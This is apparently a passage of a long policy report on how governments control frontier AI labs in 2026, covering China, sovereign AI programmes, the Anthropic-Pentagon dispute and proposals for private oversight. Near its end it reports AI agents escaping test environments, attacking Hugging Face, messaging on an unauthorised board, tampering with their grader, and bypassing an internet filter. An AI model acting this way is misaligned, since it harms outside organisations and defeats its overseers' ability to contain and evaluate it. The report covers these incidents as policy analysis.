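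The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on an AI lab, and The Cairo Review's account is one commentator's reading of Chinese policy. The argument may also underrate the harm steering can do by itself. A lab that spends much of its time on registration, official priorities and state partnerships could lose researchers and slow down while remaining private. The Cairo Review recognises this risk, and expects gradual over-steering to be a bigger danger in China than a sudden seizure.

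It lists several events that might lead Beijing to go further. A lab might become indispensable and then resist official guidance, or its model might cause a serious cyber, biological or political incident. Other possible triggers are a crisis over Taiwan, a breakthrough by an American lab, or the discovery that Chinese labs were relying on computing clusters abroad that the state could not control. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and limits on foreign use.

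Much less is known about military AI in China. Official Chinese statements give the state final authority over it and call for systems that are "safe, reliable, controllable". The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with American labs, whose models the Pentagon and intelligence agencies already use, and says that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

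That contrast may partly reflect how much each country discloses. Companies, journalists and courts have made some of the American arrangements public, but much less has been disclosed in this way in China. It is therefore unknown whether any Chinese lab has adapted a model for the Chinese army, or whether the army gets access to models before the public does. The army may not need the labs' help, because several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models.

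### Sovereign AI in other countries

Governments without frontier labs at home usually choose sovereign AI programmes. The fullest public survey of these programmes is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists only projects with government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. CNAS first published the index in April 2026, and it listed 185 projects by June.

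Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. Hardware is the most expensive part of AI and the easiest to buy. Assembling a team that can train a competitive model is harder, and CNAS finds that most countries with model projects adapt an existing open-weight model to local languages and needs.

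The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the AI investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that its totals mix announcements, contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, so they are a poor measure of what governments have built.

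A programme's budget can be a misleading guide to how many AI chips it buys. CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud at $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or up to $885,000 per chip. Argonne's planned centre would cost about $60,000 per chip, based on the minimum estimate for its first phase. The two figures cover different things, but the large gap suggests that most of Abu Dhabi's budget pays for something other than AI chips, such as software and services for government departments.

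The table compares programmes in five places. None of them has trained a frontier model.

| Programme | What the state supplies | Who operates it | American technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Money for supercomputers, and free support for companies and researchers | Mostly public computing centres | Nvidia chips in JUPITER, the largest machine |
| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Part of the cost of much larger sites | Public-private consortia | Probably American chips |
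| UK AI Research Resource | Public supercomputers for researchers | Universities | Nvidia chips in the largest machine |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised chip rental, grants and datasets | Private cloud companies and start-ups | Mostly Nvidia chips |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Money and demand from government departments | Oracle | Nvidia chips and an American cloud company |
| South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project | Grants and data | Consortia led by companies | Nvidia chips in the SK Telecom project |

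The European programmes differ greatly in scale. One AI factory, 1HealthAI in north-western Spain, has a budget of $97.1 million and will offer a supercomputer and free support for work on health. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five gigafactories, meant for training very large models, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help finance them. Britain's largest public AI machine, the Isambard-AI research facility at the University of Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and is closer in size to Lux than to a gigafactory.

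India owns less of the equipment. In 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about ₹104 billion over five years, and much of the programme helps researchers and start-ups rent chips from private cloud companies. This lets a government add computing power without building data centres, though it has to keep paying. Japan has spent heavily at home and has also joined the American Genesis Mission as its first international partner, through a $1 billion partnership.

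### How close any of them has come to the frontier

No government programme appears to have produced a frontier model. CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. It also counts 21 projects in other countries that train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, but describes their models as below the frontier.

South Korea's A.X K1 gives an idea of the distance. A group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained it with government grants on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, which the company bought itself. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them at a time, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token:

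6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

The largest training runs of 2025 probably used at least 50 times as many. Better algorithms can make up part of this gap, and A.X K1 may serve Korean users well, but a company competing at the frontier would be unlikely to train a model with so little compute.

Switzerland's Apertus is a better test of what a state can do by itself than A.X K1, for which a company led the work and supplied the chips. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a public machine and released it in 2025. It shows that public institutions can carry out a complete training run of fair size. However, Apertus was trained with far less compute than the leading commercial models, and its developers prioritised openness and covering many languages over matching those models.

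Most of the other programmes never attempted a frontier model either. The Genesis Mission is for science, the AI factories serve researchers and businesses, and Abu Dhabi wants a cloud that keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate. Their record is therefore weak evidence that a government would fail if it tried, although it shows that none has yet chosen to pay for a frontier model.

Nearly all national AI programmes depend on American companies. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all projects disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. Others started from models by Mistral of France, Google or Alibaba.

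The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, but these projects may be less independent than they look. The entry for A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, though the model was trained on Nvidia chips. CNAS doubts that any government outside China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, could soon build a large computing project without American technology.

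How much this dependence matters varies with what a government has acquired. If it has downloaded Llama's weights, Meta cannot take them back. If it owns Nvidia chips, it can keep using them, but it needs American approval or goodwill to replace ageing ones. If it relies on an American company to run its cloud, or on a model that stays on the developer's servers, it could lose the service within days, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026.

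The Genesis Mission relies on AMD, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at least as heavily as most foreign programmes rely on American suppliers, though only the US government has legal authority over those companies.

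## How the US government gained influence over private labs

The US government has gained a good deal of influence over frontier labs since 2023 without owning any of them. Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, predicted something like this in 2024 and called it soft nationalization. They expected the government to increase its control over labs gradually, using separate policies for separate problems, and to take over a lab only as a last resort.

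### Why gradual control seemed likely in 2024

Private American labs led the field in 2024, and the researchers thought the labs' models would soon matter for cyber operations and weapons. The US government had treated technological superiority as a top priority for decades, so it would want influence over matters such as who could buy a model and how well a lab guarded its weights. It could gain that influence without owning the labs. The researchers listed 13 sets of policy levers, each ranging from ordinary regulation to close government direction.

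| Area | Levers |
|---|---|
| Management | Oversight of a lab's operations, direct management, joint projects with the government |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, deployment and the use of compute |
| Security | Rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and the containment of models |
| Finance | Government shareholdings, special taxes or limits on profits |

They gave reasons why officials would prefer these levers to a takeover. American policymakers generally trust private competition to produce new technology. Some of the labs belong to companies worth over $1 trillion, such as Google and Meta, which have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight a seizure in court and in Congress. Officials also worried less than AI researchers did about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The researchers expected officials to need a few years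 to catch up, and to try milder measures in the meantime.

One early objection was that these legal and financial obstacles apply to the takeover of a normal industry. Officials would probably find a way around them if they came to believe that superintelligence would decide the balance of power between states, or that people might lose control of it. Events since 2024 are a poor test of this objection, because the Trump administration has repeatedly said that it does not want to slow AI companies down. They show more about how much influence a government can gain without a takeover.

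### Reporting duties that came and went

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to The Cairo Review, the order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government. Companies also had to report large compute clusters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then began work on detailed reporting rules.

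The order's reporting duties gave the government information by law, but companies still decided what to train, when to release it and who could use it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending those duties. The government thus gave up one of its earliest means of influence over the labs, which suggests that its control has not grown steadily.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

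The next conflict was over how the government could use a model it had bought. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account and sets out the facts neither side disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of War gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

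Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every departmental contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

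Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He accepted that they might prove vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on improving their reliability.

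The government saw the dispute as being about who commands the armed forces. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Anthropic replied that it sought no part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions covered only broad categories of use. The distinction is reasonable but does not fully answer the government's complaint, because banning a category of use still limits what commanders can do.

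At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside their military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

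### Two courts and two answers

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour on 26 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block the designation made under the other law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeal judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

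Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access the model after delivery. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the procurement law it relied on. She noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after the February announcements, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

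On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. He and Judge Neomi Rao did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the legal test depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they also found that the designation was a response to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the parallel designation.

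The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to nearly any lab that supplies the government, because the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would also count as a risk. A lab negotiating with the department now has to consider that a refusal could cost it business with defence contractors as well as its own contract.

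The ruling's practical effect is narrower than Trump's original announcement. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The ruling may not be final, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

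The government tried to gain control over how Anthropic's AI could be used, first through pressure and then through procurement law. Anthropic did not change its terms, but the government gained the power, for now, to exclude the company from defence work. When suppliers accept the "any lawful use" clause, the defence department gains control over use through an ordinary contract.

### Early access to Mythos and other models

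While the two sides were in court, parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Lin's August ruling describes talks about using it in various sensitive settings, in addition to the reported work for the National Security Agency. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public and offered to help the government defend against the risks, and it kept control over the model's release. The government gained access to a capability that most people could not use, by agreement and without a legal order.

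The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control by calling a model too dangerous for general release. This seems too strong. Anthropic conceded that somebody should restrict the model, but that could be a company, a court or an independent body, not only a government. Still, the episode gave officials a good reason to ask about the next model before its release.

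The US government already had a body that could test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that labs submit voluntarily. In 2026 the department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in submitting models, but soon took it down. The Cairo Review describes the removal as a sign of disagreement over how to deal with models like Mythos without a clear legal framework.

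The White House was also unsure, withdrawing a planned executive order in late May and issuing a slightly modified version in June. The order sets up a voluntary 30-day channel for early access, with classified tests and protection for confidential information. It does not require a licence or government approval for frontier models.

The labs thus formally agreed to give the government information and early access to their models. The 2023 order required companies to report their own test results, and the June order goes further by letting government evaluators test the models themselves. It is also weaker, because a lab can legally decline, though few may want to, since the same government buys their models and controls exports.

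### The restriction on Fable 5

The government acted more forcefully in the same month, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 ready for public use, so the government overruled a lab's decision about a product on the market.

The reasons remain disputed, and much of the detail is still classified or contested. The government's case seems to have been based on a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of one but had provided no evidence or details. The company maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The Cairo Review also raises the possibility of secret evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but calls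 this unlikely to have been the main reason.

Here the government used export control law to take over a decision about access. Researchers at Convergence Analysis had thought the government might seek strong control over national-security uses of AI and leave commercial products largely alone. The Fable 5 order suggests that the two are hard to separate, because a model sold to ordinary customers can also help someone break into computer networks.

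Amazon's reported warning to officials also gave a cloud provider an unexpected role. The Cairo Review expects such companies to become unofficial regulators, with labs, cloud providers and the government influencing who can use a model. Officials, agencies and companies appear to have worked out the process in June as they went. This was a less orderly route to state control than the carefully chosen policy packages that the Convergence Analysis researchers had in mind.

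OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also began as a restricted preview. That alone does not show that officials made the decision, because a lab may limit a release for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### The White House Accord

Trump met industry executives at the White House on 29 September and signed an accord with six companies, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

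Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary, according to MeriTalk (2026), so the accord did not give the state any decision about a model's training, release or use. Officials can publicly hold the companies to the commitments, which is a mild form of pressure, but the accord's main effect will depend on whether later rules make them mandatory.

### The Super Intelligence Force

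On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's AI policy. The name follows Trump's decision to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

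According to a reported charter described by Hindustan Times, the three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Department of War. The charter also lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members. The outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

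Michael negotiated with Amodei over Claude and wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the supply-chain designation. Lin found the memorandum inadequate. Michael now helps lead the group that will recommend how the government should oversee Anthropic and its competitors.

The group's work covers biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. It must also report on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. Its charter reportedly directs it to consider whether the law should require labs to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government.

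Clayton seems to favour such a requirement. On 17 October he said that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat" and called incident reporting a central priority. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said that officials immediately instructed the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Under a reporting law, officials would not have to find out about such cases by other means. The more serious agent incidents of July 2026 are further reason for such a law.

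The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. The clearest follow-up before December came from the Justice Department, which announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, draft guidance on prosecutions, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Most of this work concerns the misuse of AI and the protection of American technology, so it gives the government little new say over what labs build or release.

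Two Democratic members of Congress criticised Clayton's group for lacking legal force. Lori Trahan said it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to real protections or only good publicity. Their criticism applies to much of what the administration did in 2026, because a president can change or drop a task force, an executive order or an informal understanding with a lab as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirements.

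### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will control its committees and be able to demand documents and testimony. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

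New laws are also more likely. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, mandatory incident reports, and independent audits after a lab decides a model is ready but before its release. Her plan would legally require some of what labs now do voluntarily. Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws, because most Democratic proposals would let states go further than federal rules.

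In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. However, he estimated the next morning that Democrats would have at most 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats also disagree about whether AI companies should need licences and how liable they should be for harm. Bills with support from both parties therefore have the best chance.

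Trump will keep most of the tools his administration used in 2026, since export controls and supply-chain designations don't need a new vote in Congress. But the new majorities can call his officials to explain decisions like the Fable 5 order, whose grounds are still largely secret.

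## The case for private labs under public rules

The US government intervened in the work of frontier labs several times in 2026, often without a settled procedure. Some people would respond by writing clear public rules. Private companies would keep building frontier models, and a separate authority would set and enforce limits. Supporters disagree about how strict the limits should be, but they don't want a government to own or run the labs.

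### Why supporters want private labs

Much of the case rests on competition. Several labs can try different methods at once, and each can copy whatever works for the others. Amodei (2026) applies this to safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" by showing that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would compete on safety too. A single state lab would have no domestic rivals to learn from.

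Private investors also bear the losses when a lab spends more than it earns. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) estimates Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and forecasts a loss of about $14 billion for OpenAI in 2026. Taxpayers would have borne such losses in a state programme. But private funding only partly protects the public. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth is in those shares. A crash would hurt many households that never chose to back a lab. Investors also don't automatically pay for damage to other people's computers or health, which is why liability law matters so much to this view.

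The small number of frontier firms makes regulation easier. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that the government can keep track of them without greatly expanding its capabilities. He would regulate the firms instead of individual models, because labs update their models almost weekly and any fixed definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date.

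A regulator that does not build models can more easily refuse to approve one. To do the same, a government with its own lab would have to halt a project it had funded with public money and perhaps relied on for its security. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. That fear would also put pressure on a regulator, but a regulator has less to lose from a delay than the agency running the project.

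### How licensed private overseers would work

Ball's framework is a detailed plan for public rules with little direct state regulation. It has five steps:

1. A legislature sets up a commission with the power to license private overseers. In a federal version, its members would include the heads of government science and standards bodies, along with people whom Congress and the president appoint.
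2. The commission licenses organisations that have technical and legal expertise and can show that they are independent of the industry.
3. Each overseer publishes safety and security standards. A lab that wants to join chooses an overseer, which certifies the lab if it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. The certified lab gets a "safe harbour". People harmed by a user's misuse of its models can no longer sue the lab for damages.
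5. An overseer can withdraw this protection from a lab that breaks the standards. The commission audits the overseers in turn and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

When an overseer loses its licence, every lab under it loses its safe harbour, including labs that followed the rules. Ball wants this to deter labs from choosing the most lenient overseer, since one careless lab could end the protection for all of them. He calls revocation a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. But there are so few frontier labs that revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits overnight. The commission might therefore hesitate to do it, and overseers that were merely too lenient could keep their licences.

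Ball justifies the safe harbour by comparing AI to the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. But a lab loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and it stays liable for harm from its own use of its models. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from a lab's testing environment and starts defrauding strangers. An overseer's security standards might help prevent an accident like that, but an annual audit could easily miss a badly configured test that lasts a few days.

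### The alternative of direct state regulation

Under direct regulation, one public agency writes the rules and enforces them on every lab. Ball thinks the labs would lobby such an agency, as would lawyers, media companies, the health-care industry and others whose work AI threatens. He also expects it to adopt new technology slowly and run short of money. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had broad support in Congress for its work on AI chips, yet it lacked the funds and modern computer systems to do the job properly. Competing overseers could try different methods, including using AI to check AI, and a lab could switch to an overseer with lower costs.

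The main weakness of Ball's plan is that labs can decline to join. A lab that does not fear lawsuits could stay out, whereas a public agency can bind even unwilling companies. Overseers that compete for labs' business also have a reason to go easy on them, which is the problem Ball's drastic penalty is supposed to solve.

Amodei's 30 November sequel to his September essay combines private testers with compulsory rules. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants either a government body or licensed third parties to test and audit frontier labs. Authorities could follow a clear procedure to stop a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every AI rule. Unlike Ball, who would give labs relief from some lawsuits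 if they joined, Amodei would require them to take part and offer no such relief.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter use of private assessors. The government would set a maximum level of risk for each company, for example less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and independent assessors would judge whether a company exceeded it. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Assessors could not compete by lowering the standard, but they would need a credible way to measure the risk, and the AI Futures Project accepts that the system might be difficult to run well.

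### Sacks and Huang

Some prominent opponents of state ownership want fewer public rules than Ball or Amodei do. In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised a bill that would give the government a half stake in the big AI companies. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he said was already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He feared that officials with their own AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and give benefits only to people who behaved as the state wished.

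Sacks has good reason to worry about concentrating so much power. But a government can gain some of that power through contracts and orders without owning a share of a lab, and a private company could use a popular model to influence what people believe. His warning therefore supports limits on how both governments and companies use AI. Yet when Amodei called for common rules in September, Sacks dismissed the idea as an attempt to form a cartel.

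Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports his reply that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips, and that he recommends them to his family but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. Huang was arguing against export controls, which cost Nvidia sales, not about who should own the labs. Still, his point weakens one argument for a new Manhattan Project, because chips have many ordinary civilian uses. It is less convincing for the weights of a model like Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public.

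Huang does accept some outside checks. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he said in September that labs unable to control their models should not release them, and he supported using auditors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest evidence for this camp to explain comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents, about 95% of them running on an unreleased research model, escaped from their isolated environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system that graded them.

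Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

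Competition for customers did not prevent these incidents, and the victims had no part in the tests. However, the labs had few binding federal rules to follow, and no regulator had clear authority to stop a dangerous internal test. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against letting labs regulate themselves, but weaker evidence against private labs overseen by a capable regulator.

By the end of July, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI. thezvi counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option to slow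 down later, not a pause now. Anthropic had called for such an option in June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

### What the labs did next

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

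Another OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

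Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mynavi News reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, plans to move more than 100 others, and may extend the delay if its protections are still inadequate in January.

These decisions show that a private lab will sometimes give up time and probably revenue without being ordered to. The best example is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product. But the labs decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and OpenAI's August measures did not prevent the September escape. Both labs also kept releasing top models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that before its share sale that month, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors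 that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

In September Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. OpenAI made the same promise within a day, and the White House Accord also calls for outside auditing. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds Anthropic's pledge credible because it requires the company to spend money and give up secrecy, and because the evaluators may publish bad news.

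Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who has long criticised technology executives' manifestos, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing can embarrass a lab but can't stop it. The evaluators' funding is also a problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile account, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

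### Why people draw different lessons

Much of the disagreement is about what caused the July break-in. Il Foglio blames a badly configured test, so it wants certified containment, quick incident reports and full civil liability for negligent releases, and sees little need for an agreement on pace. Amodei thinks the agents' behaviour matters more than the limited damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, with aims just as far from what their developers intended, might be able to take over the entire internet. Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he reached that forecast.

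In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames a commercial race among companies with few restraints and doubts that the industry can police itself. His argument implies that a pause offers little security if it depends on executives' goodwill. Supporters of private labs see the pauses of 2026 as evidence that companies can respond faster than a legislature. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues similarly in Townhall, preferring the voluntary accord to years of agency rule-making.

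Both explanations of the break-in are partly true. Faulty test environments played a part at OpenAI and Anthropic, so better engineering would probably have prevented some of the harm. But two leading labs, including the one that most emphasises safety, made related mistakes within months of each other, so the problem is hard to blame on one careless company.

### What Amodei's call for pacing concedes

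Amodei still wants private companies to build frontier AI, but he concedes that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" in which competition makes them reckless. Anthropic could promise on its own to admit evaluators, but he says that a common limit on the pace of progress needs the whole industry, and eventually other governments, to take part. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to faster rivals, even if every lab would prefer a slower race.

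Antitrust law keeps private labs competing, but it may also stop them from agreeing to be more careful. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to pace development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs can discuss joint limits.

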